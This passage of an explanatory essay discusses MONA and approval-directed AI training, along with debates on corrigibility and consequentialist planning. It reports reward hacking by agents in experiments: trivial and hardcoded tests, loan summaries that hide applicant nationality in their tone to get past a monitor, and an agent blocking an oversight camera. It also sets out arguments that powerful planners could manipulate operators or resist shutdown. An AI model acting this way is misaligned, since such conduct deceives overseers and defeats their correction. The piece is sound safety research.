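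The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Without this instruction, the ordinary agent still learned to cheat, but the MONA agent learned nothing new.

Filan asked Lindner why MONA would avoid trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner agreed that if the grades reflected only correctness, training would give the agent no particular reason to avoid trivial tests or to start writing them. He thought the main explanation was probably that the grader slightly preferred thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered the grader a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate tests perfectly but finds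 ten identical ones odd.

MONA's success here probably depended on the approval mildly favoring good work. But the ordinary agent had the same grader and still cheated, so that preference does not explain why the two agents behaved differently.

Under both methods, the agent sometimes cheated in a way that takes only one step, which MONA is not designed to prevent. It wrote reasonable tests, then a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. Lindner said this happened more often under ordinary training, and that the length penalty limited it.

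### Loan decisions and a change of tone

In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so the best it could average without using nationality was

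$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

A monitoring model penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored well above it. Both almost entirely avoided penalties from the monitor. To find out how the ordinary agent scored higher, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the original correct decision. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, but the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, so nationality was affecting the ordinary agent's decisions.

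The ordinary agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was listed as Welsh, but described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income when she was listed as English. Farquhar and colleagues believe this was the first demonstration that ordinary reinforcement learning can lead a language model to hide information in this way.

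One run suggests that the monitor did not cause the agent to hide nationality. In that run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality through tone instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

In another test, a frozen copy of the original model read the agent's summaries and made the decisions instead. Early in ordinary training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, because any reader is inclined to reject a gloomy application. The hack therefore began as something close to a single-step trick. Later the agent did much better, because it had learned to coordinate its two steps by writing summaries that it could interpret but the frozen model could not.

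This experiment tests short-sighted training better than it tests foresighted approval. The first-step score only penalized references to nationality and did not reward useful summaries. Lindner told Filan that the team was surprised the MONA agent did so well without that reward. The applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the agent could repeat everything relevant. Lindner expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries.

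Lindner was also unsure that the result would hold under stronger training. If a summary happens to differ slightly between Welsh and English applicants, MONA still rewards the agent for picking up on the difference when it decides. He guessed that the agent had not been good enough at picking up on such differences, or that it had not been trained hard enough to do so.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 points for each step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the time penalty never exceeds 0.5 and pushing in the second box always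 increases the total reward.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed an expert policy that pushes in one box as intended. They based their approval of each action on how much reward the expert could expect after it. The expert never pushes in a second box, so blocking the camera doesn't raise its expected reward and therefore earns no extra approval.

In the main version, the agent was a table of values, and the researchers could set exactly how many steps of future reward it took into account (its horizon). With a horizon of one step (MONA), it pushed in one box. As they lengthened the horizon, it began to block the camera from some starting positions, and eventually from nearly all of them. According to Lindner, the change comes when the horizon is long enough to reach from blocking the camera to the payoff.

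The researchers then added random errors to the approval. A short-sighted agent with a poor overseer often failed to do the task at all, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for the errors without leading to hacking. Lindner put the workable horizon at roughly five to 15 steps in one such case, and said the errors did much less damage than he had expected. The workable range narrows as the overseer gets worse, because the agent needs a longer horizon to overcome the errors but still starts hacking at about the same horizon.

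When the researchers removed approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers won't normally know how many steps a hack takes, so they will have to guess cautiously.

They also trained small neural networks on the original task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the data DeepMind released. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

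The researchers also tested whether MONA works only by making agents less likely to discover the bad strategy. They took a network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. So training on approved single steps can remove an established multi-step strategy, at least in a very simple world.

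The random errors in these experiments are a mild test of bad oversight, as Lindner acknowledged to Filan. An overseer who makes random mistakes will rarely reward every step of a subtle hack, but one with a systematic bias might. Lindner thought it an open question whether people have such biases, but expected that they don't. The simulated expert also took no account of the second box, so the camera experiments did not test the more dangerous case of partial foresight.

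### When approval depends on outcomes

One version of the loan task tested something similar. The researchers had a frozen model read the summary and make a decision, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still received no credit for its own second step, so it could not gain by coordinating with its future self. It could still gain by influencing the frozen model, and it quickly learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone because this led the frozen model to make more "correct" decisions. This is a practical example of Ngo's argument that approval can recreate the incentives of an ordinary reward.

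Farquhar and colleagues describe this arrangement as conceptually related to *decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020 to stop agents from tampering with their feedback. In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, chosen separately. Suppose Hugh would rate an honest action 0.8 and a tampering action 0.1, but tampering makes every rating read 1. An ordinary learner receives 0.8 for the honest action and 1 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

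Now suppose the agent tampers half the time and, independently, asks about either action. Whichever one it asks about, half of the ratings it receives are false. The averages are

$$\text{honest: } \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0.8) = 0.9 \qquad\qquad \text{tamper: } \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(0.1) = 0.55$$

Tampering inflates both averages by making ratings false, but the false ratings no longer go specifically to the action that caused them, so the agent learns to be honest. This protects against corrupted ratings, but not against accurate ratings of a result the designers should not have been rewarding, as in the loan task.

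MONA therefore requires approval to depend on how good an action seems, without anyone checking what it leads to. The paper lists six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help him finish the task himself | Excludes plans he could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | He has to understand why it helps |
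| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task himself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward | The agent can nudge him into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

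Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases. It lets the agent do things that the overseer can evaluate but would not have thought of.

Some kinds of feedback about results are riskier than others. In the discussion of the team's blog post, Shah considered an agent that books a restaurant table by clicking through a website. He would let the overseer see the page that each click opens before rating the click, since this seems safe and prevents silly mistakes. An overseer who carelessly approves a click on the menu can approve going back at the next step. Shah expected the agent to sometimes click the wrong link but still book the table.

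### Approval from a learned judge

In a real application, the approval would probably come from a model trained to predict it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox by training two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

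These figures don't establish that learned approval is safe. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million for the original networks, and most of Heath's configurations were run only once. An agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole has little opportunity to get two. Heath thinks longer training might make the agent competent or might teach it to hack. He also notes that the classifiers' signal may have been too weak to teach the agent any coherent behaviour.

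Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of making chatbots helpful, "is kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize one response at a time. He therefore thought that research on the biases of human raters could help identify which flaws in approval are dangerous. MONA differs from current practice mainly for agents that work for a long time. Designers might let such an agent work for an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the result.

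Lindner most wanted to see experiments in realistic settings. The team had tried more complex experiments, but training language models over many steps was difficult at the time. In one abandoned experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, sometimes using their opening bids as secret signals, but always went back to bidding up to what the items were worth to them, just as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

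### No guarantee against long-term plans

Farquhar and colleagues state three main limitations. MONA does not address bad single actions, such as flattering a user or making a plan look better than it is. An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than one trained ordinarily, which may mean giving up good strategies that people can't understand. MONA also does not guarantee that the agent has no multi-step plans.

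The first limitation makes the length of a step important. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the designers are confident the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up something they can't undo. For a very capable agent, that step might be short, and nobody knows how short.

Shortening an agent's horizon does not always make it safer and less effective in a predictable way. The paper gives an example in which an agent chooses between two paths, each with three rewards.

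| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | First two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, and so does one that looks at all three steps. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends up with −91. The one-step agent does well by luck. It could also reach the start of a long hack by luck, if the first steps earned good ratings, and then need only a short horizon to complete it. Lindner said the team found no assumptions that it was happy with and that would give a strong guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

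An agent might also form a long-term plan deliberately, by thinking about its own goals and situation and choosing a present action that commits its later selves to serving those goals. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern and trace it largely to Ngo's essay. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but training might select for other useful qualities that happen to come with the tendency.

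### Does the agent plan?

Lindner told Filan that MONA restricts an agent's ability to plan but also rewards good long-term plans that people understand. These descriptions are compatible if the restriction is on which strategies the agent can learn through training, not on which ones it can think of. The paper allows that an agent may be able to reason about strategies its overseer wouldn't understand, and claims only that training won't teach it to use them. Lindner confirmed to Filan that the work was about bad behaviour that training rewards, rather than bad behaviour the model already had.

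The experiments do not show whether the language models planned. In the main camera experiment, the researchers set the agent's planning depth themselves, so that experiment provides no evidence on this question. For Gemini, they examined only its output and scores. Swapping an applicant's nationality showed that the ordinary agent used this information, but not whether it was planning for the decision when it wrote the summary. Training could have produced a habit of writing gloomy summaries for English applicants and a habit of rejecting gloomy applications. Training could have adjusted these habits to fit each other without the agent looking ahead in either step.

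An absence of hacking is equally ambiguous. A MONA agent that writes thorough tests might do so by habit, because it predicts what the grader will think, or as part of a longer plan that currently requires good tests, and it would score the same in each case. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations with the methods that revealed look-ahead in chess networks. They would check whether the model already represents its later program while writing the tests, and whether altering that representation changes the tests.

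## Does the demand for results lead back to optimizing outcomes?

An agent trained on Hugh's approval of single steps doesn't learn strategies whose value Hugh cannot see. This rules out some harmful strategies, which is MONA's purpose, but it also rules out good ones. Anyone who wants better results can have Hugh rate each action after seeing how it turns out, or can drop his ratings and reward the results. The agent may then learn strategies Hugh would never have thought of, including some he would have rejected.

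Christiano expected the sacrifice to be small. In a discussion of act-based agents, he said he saw no reason why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage to one that learns from rewards, though he could see why an imitator would be. He thought developers could tolerate an oversight overhead of less than 1%. The other person in the discussion expected dependence on humans to be a significant weakness once AI systems compete.

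### Judging a move before the game is over

Ngo thought the sacrifice would be large. In his 2020 case against myopic training, his example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo's reward came from a simple program that checked who had won. To train it by approval, someone would first have had to understand the advantages of each of its moves. Ngo thought this would have set AlphaGo back by years or decades.

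Suppose a program plays a million practice games and makes 100 moves in each. Training on results takes a million automatic checks of the final board, while training on approval takes 100 million judgements of single moves. A model of the judge can supply most of these judgements, so the main difficulty is finding a judge who already plays better than the program will after training.

Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. An overseer who rates actions in advance has to decide immediately whether the email is good. With ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 at first, then a high or low reward when the reply arrives. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after someone has tried it.

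This advantage depends on how soon the results arrive. Nobody can wait decades to find out whether a plan was good, so Ngo accepted that long plans need forecasts under any method. Shah agreed that someone has to predict which actions lead to good long-term results, but he did not want to leave this to the agent, because nobody knew how to be confident that it would choose what people would consider good. Ngo also conceded that myopic training would look more competitive if learning algorithms turned out to be bad at tracing a late reward back to the action that earned it. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for tasks like Go, where the result comes quickly and nobody can dispute it.

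### Rating with hindsight

Ngo suggested an intermediate option he called *semi-myopia*. The overseer watches the whole sequence of events and then rates each action in it. Training still reinforces each action based only on its own rating, but the rating now reflects what actually happened.

Suppose Arthur can send an airline one of three letters asking for a refund. In hindsight, Hugh gives the letter a score of 1 if a notice arrives that the airline has approved the refund, and 0.2 if no notice arrives. The third letter is a vague request that usually triggers an automatic approval notice but never leads to any money.

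| Letter | Hugh's rating in advance | Chance of a notice | Average rating in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.7 | 30% | 0.44 |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 60% | 0.68 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 95% | 0.96 |

If Arthur can send only the first two letters, hindsight helps, because Arthur learns to send the blunt letter, which Hugh had underestimated. If all three are available, Arthur learns to send the third, which gets Hugh nothing, even though Hugh would have rated it lowest in advance.

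Ngo described the same problem for longer sequences. If an agent's first *n* actions make the overseer think that the next state is wonderful, and the overseer then looks back over the sequence, he will rate all *n* actions highly. Ordinary training would reinforce the same actions if the overseer gave a high reward at the end. Ngo therefore objected to claiming both that myopic training is safe because it ignores results and that it is competitive because the overseer can look at them. Shah agreed that an overseer who fears manipulation over *n* steps should not let the agent take *n* steps before rating them. He thought a fair comparison would give the overseer the same information under myopic and ordinary training.

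Even then, the two methods differ, because an overseer who rates actions in hindsight still has to look at them. Hugh might read the vague letter, see that it could never have produced a refund, and mark it down despite the notice. An automatic reward for the notice would not give him that chance. His protection depends on how carefully he reads a letter that seems to have worked.

Hindsight can also expose manipulation. Ngo gave the example of an agent whose plan changes greatly when its supervisor starts paying more attention, which suggests that the original plan was manipulative. He eventually favoured some myopic supervision within a mostly ordinary training process. The MONA camera experiments give this compromise a little support, since in them a slightly longer horizon made up for a careless overseer without bringing back the hack.

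### Where a stronger overseer gets its foresight

Shah answered the AlphaGo comparison by proposing an overseer stronger than the agent. The agent could then become much better than any human while remaining worse than its overseer, and it could still surprise people with strategies the overseer would have found. Shah conceded that if developers want an agent stronger than its overseer, myopic training probably has little or no advantage over ordinary training.

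Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for building such an overseer. Suppose Arthur can already answer questions roughly as well as Hugh can in an hour. When Hugh faces a harder question, he breaks it into ten parts, gives each part to a copy of Arthur, and spends an hour combining the answers. This group is slow and expensive, but it can do better than Hugh or Arthur alone. The developers then train a new Arthur to give the group's answers quickly, or to take the actions the group would approve of. In the next round, Hugh works with ten copies of the new Arthur.

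If every question splits neatly and training loses nothing, the hours of thought behind an answer after *n* rounds are

$$T_n = 1 + 10\,T_{n-1}, \qquad T_0 = 1$$

This gives 11 hours after one round, 111 after two and 1,111,111 after six, or about 127 years of continuous thought, though Hugh himself never spends more than an hour on a question. Researchers call the ideal limit of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can question assistants who have assistants of their own, and so on without end.

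The group's foresight comes from its tree of questions. If Hugh asks whether Arthur should book a fifty-minute connection, one assistant might estimate the likely delay and another might work out what Hugh would miss if he were late. Together they compare the options by their predicted results. This is consequentialist reasoning, and every round adds more of it. The optimization has moved from the agent to the group that judges its actions.

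Leela Chess Zero improves in a similar way. Its network learns to match the moves its search program chooses, and a better network makes the search stronger. Leela became superhuman at chess with much of its feedback attached to single moves, so judging moves in advance need not be the handicap that Ngo described. But the search also relies on the network's estimates of who will win, which the network learned from finished games, so the search's judgments depend partly on results. Hugh's group has no record of results for a kind of decision that nobody has made before.

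Moving the optimization to the overseer lets people read the questions and answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the group reasons well. In the discussion of his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagined competent adults from a century before linear algebra trying to invent it, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next person. He thought they would fail no matter how many people took part or how good their notes were, because each would need much longer than an hour to absorb the concepts already in the notes.

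Byrnes was discussing people with no long-term memory, not iterated amplification, but a single round of amplification has much the same problem. Further rounds might help, because training teaches the next Arthur some of what the group worked out, so Arthur doesn't have to relearn it from notes. That works only if training can teach Arthur to use new concepts as fluently as someone who has studied them for months.

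Errors can also spread through the tree. The participant who had tried to redefine myopic training in the debate with Ngo thought independent errors in HCH's answers would be fine, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that many other answers depended on. Suppose each assistant is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, taking the majority answer from three assistants reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. But if all three are copies of Arthur with the same mistaken belief, taking the majority answer doesn't reduce the errors that belief causes.

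Ngo considered iterated amplification important, but he didn't see why the group should rate single actions rather than produce rewards. With rewards, the group could look at what happened and correct earlier evaluations that turned out to be wrong. It could also put less effort into each evaluation, and he expected evaluation to take far more resources than any other part of the process.

Hubinger replied that the group does not have to evaluate the agent's actions. In *imitative amplification*, the group produces its own answer and training moves the agent's answer closer to it. This removes the reward for manipulating the group, but Ngo doubts that imitators can keep up with agents trained in other ways.

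Someone else in the discussion asked what would make training produce an agent that tries to do what HCH would do in pursuit of X, rather than one that pursues X directly. Hubinger thought the difference mattered, since a true imitator would copy even HCH's odd habits. But if HCH pursues X competently, the two agents will usually give the same answers, so training can rarely distinguish them.

### Is the danger in the plan?

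The group might produce a dangerous plan even if none of its members has a goal of its own. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in a written conversation that Soares moderated in September 2021. Ngo observed that the brain's visual system can recognize objects without pursuing any outcome, and asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that "the work you're trying to do" is consequentialist, not the system that does it.

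Yudkowsky gave the example of a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind but produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing the people next to it would lead to more paperclips, its outputs may kill them. His point was that some actions lead to more paperclips whether or not anyone wants paperclips, so any sufficiently strong search for such actions is dangerous.

Yudkowsky also considered a system whose developers select for plans that get people to press "approve". He regarded this as another search for a path to an outcome, in this case the button press. This objection applies to an agent that tries to obtain recorded approval, but less clearly to Christiano's Arthur, who acts on what Hugh *would* say. Yudkowsky then supposed that the developers had avoided this problem and built exactly the planner they wanted. Its plans would still lead to high-scoring outcomes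 when people carried them out.

In his notes on the conversation, Soares imagined a plan for founding a company that makes its owner rich almost every time someone follows it. To be that reliable, the plan has to cover how to respond to rivals and other obstacles, perhaps by finding and exploiting rivals' psychological weaknesses. Soares thought such a plan was frightening no matter who or what had written it. He compared it to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself when it hits a mirror. People who want to be able to stop the plan or change its aim need it to correct for every kind of interference except their own.

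An approval-directed agent seems to offer this exception, since Arthur could ask Hugh about each step and stop when Hugh withdrew his approval. Soares anticipated a similar idea. He argued that a person and an AI system who keep revising a plan together are still following a "plan" in his sense, and that this plan will have the same property to the extent that it works.

But this depends on what counts as working. If Hugh might lose interest in founding a company, a procedure that stops when he loses interest is less likely to produce a company than one that persuades him to continue. Hugh may still prefer the procedure that stops. The argument shows that letting him keep control makes a procedure somewhat less reliable, but not how much less.

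In another reply, Ngo imagined a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for it even if nobody is in that situation. The system reasons about consequences, but it does not choose what to write in order to bring them about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce it. He also pointed out that someone could add one line of code to give it a description of the real world. A plan that would harm its readers in a hypothetical situation might also harm them in the real one.

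Ngo then asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system that designs microscopic machines spent that 1% thinking about how to kill its operators, it would be lethal. Ngo's proposal would therefore work only if the system never finished working out how to kill them.

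Another suggestion was to let the system write only a short, general description of a plan. Yudkowsky said that he could easily write a program that safely printed an instruction to save the world, but that what mattered was how much work it took to find a useful plan. Ngo also suggested training agents on tasks that take only hours or days, so that they lose track of what they are doing over longer periods. Yudkowsky thought this limit could help but might not hold. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 words or word fragments and could then handle about 4,000.

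Yudkowsky didn't claim that a safe planner was impossible. He usually compared a planner to a system that drives red cars, which will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too unless someone specifically works to prevent it. He thought a machine that only proved theorems might be much easier to make safe, but he couldn't see how theorems alone would stop other people from building dangerous AI. Ngo was more interested in the first systems to surpass humans at research, and thought their training could make them much less single-minded than Yudkowsky's argument suggested.

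Their disagreement therefore depends heavily on how difficult the work is. Booking flights doesn't require a plan that overcomes every obstacle, and Hugh can give up some reliability in exchange for control. The argument is stronger if the agent must do something no human can do and must succeed despite determined opposition.

### Consequentialism or imitation

Byrnes had offered a way to keep some of the benefits of planning with less of the danger. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), he distinguished preferences about future states of the world, which he identified with consequentialism, from other kinds of preference. He doubted that an agent that cared only about future states could be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or turn it off. Even an agent that wanted whatever future its overseer wanted might resist being turned off, and might take the overseer's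 brain apart to find out exactly what the overseer wanted.

He thought that whether an AI system can be turned off depends on how events unfold, not just on how they end. He also argued that an agent with preferences about how events unfold could be stable, meaning it would have no reason to rewrite them. A commenter objected that these are still preferences about consequences, and that Turner had found they could lead to even more power-seeking than preferences about states. The objection is reasonable for some preferences of this kind, but it is weaker for an agent that considers only the rating of its present action, because such an agent gains nothing by making later events go a certain way.

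By 2026, Byrnes was arguing that superintelligent AI would be ruthless unless someone invented a new technique to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he starts by observing that an AI system that founds successful companies or invents new sciences can't be acting at random. It must find the right actions somehow, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, or it may imitate humans.

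He attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, and says this is why they are not ruthless. But he believes imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans already know, so developers who want superintelligence will have to use consequentialism, either by changing language models or replacing them. He thinks a strong search for results turns an innocent aim such as making someone happy into a reason to drug them, and turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

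Approval-direction doesn't fit neatly into this division. Arthur's foresight comes from the overseer, Hugh, who is a consequentialist with human sympathies, so Arthur could achieve impressive results without having desires about the future himself. Byrnes's argument then applies to Hugh. If Hugh's judgement has to go far beyond human knowledge, we need an explanation of how it could, and an amplified Hugh can't simply imitate people who already know the answers.

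Commenters on Byrnes's essay made a stronger case against him than the optimist he invented for it did. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so evidence from older models may not show where newer ones get their abilities. The same commenter suggested a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it became more consequentialist. Humans invented writing and science by consequentialist means, after all, and most people are not ruthless.

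Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers seal millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then open it to see whether the models have built up new sciences, as humans did. He thought current models could not do this. If improved models could, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argued that they would have to judge those ideas by their results, and that as they learned more this way, the original human text would influence them less.

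Another participant was more hopeful, giving developers a better than 50% chance of keeping such models' good character if they kept training the models to behave well while they learned. Byrnes replied that this training works because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest statements. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then lied, the same training would produce lies. A model that had moved far from human text might no longer respond as expected. Developers could use a fixed judge instead, but a strong learner would find the judge's weaknesses, and a weak correction might not be enough.

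It seems harder to answer the objection that an agent could learn from results while something else checked those results against its values. People often do this when they set themselves subgoals that fit their values, learn to pursue them effectively, and notice when success starts to conflict with what they care about. Approval could provide that check, since Hugh could let Arthur learn from whether refunds arrive and still reject dishonest letters. This would not satisfy Byrnes if Arthur's letters became too subtle for Hugh to judge, but it shows that results don't have to be the only thing an agent learns from.

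Byrnes restated his expectation in June 2026 in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, again making an exception for a possible breakthrough by researchers. His claim is about systems that nobody has built, and he acknowledged in the earlier essay that current models provide no evidence of that kind either way.

### Pressure to be consistent

A separate argument is that capable agents will drift towards optimizing outcomes because inconsistency is wasteful. For example, an agent might swap five apples for two oranges and then swap the oranges for four apples, ending up with one apple fewer. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent can avoid such losses by assigning consistent values to outcomes and maximizing their expected total.

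Shah argued that this doesn't let us predict how an agent will behave, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground is consistent if it values exactly those twitches. An agent that always takes the action Hugh rates highest also maximizes some utility function, but that doesn't mean it accumulates resources or pursues a long-term goal.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker version of the argument. She agreed that consistency rules out no behaviour, but thought it could still make some behaviour more likely, depending on whether an agent's actions fit its actual preferences. She compared two couples sitting in parked cars that look the same from outside. The couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea are more likely to drive off than the couple who are happy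 where they are.

In another of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and still can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants to save the user money, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions. Grace expects changes like this to make agents less wasteful, and so to make them pursue goals more forcefully on average.

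The example works differently for an approval-directed agent. Suppose Hugh considers each offer separately and rates accepting it above refusing it. Arthur accepts all three and has no internal conflict, because he took the highest-rated action every time, but Hugh has lost a dollar a week. Grace mentions a similar case, in which an assistant's choices are consistent by its own standards but not by its owner's, so the owner has a reason to change the assistant.

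Hugh can prevent the loss by considering what each purchase will lead to before he rates it, which makes his approval depend more on results. He doesn't have to judge by results alone, though. If he gives every dishonest letter a rating of 0, he may miss some refunds, but nobody can use that rule to lead him through a cycle of choices that leaves him worse off by his own standards.

Grace also expects pressure from the people who make AI systems and from competition between agents. This pressure could affect Arthur even if he has no reason to change himself. A company that compares several assistants by how much money they save customers will favour the one that refused the upgrade, and might also favour one that wins refunds dishonestly. Grace does not claim to know how strong such pressures are, and she notes that humans are still inconsistent after having hundreds of thousands of years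 to become consistent.
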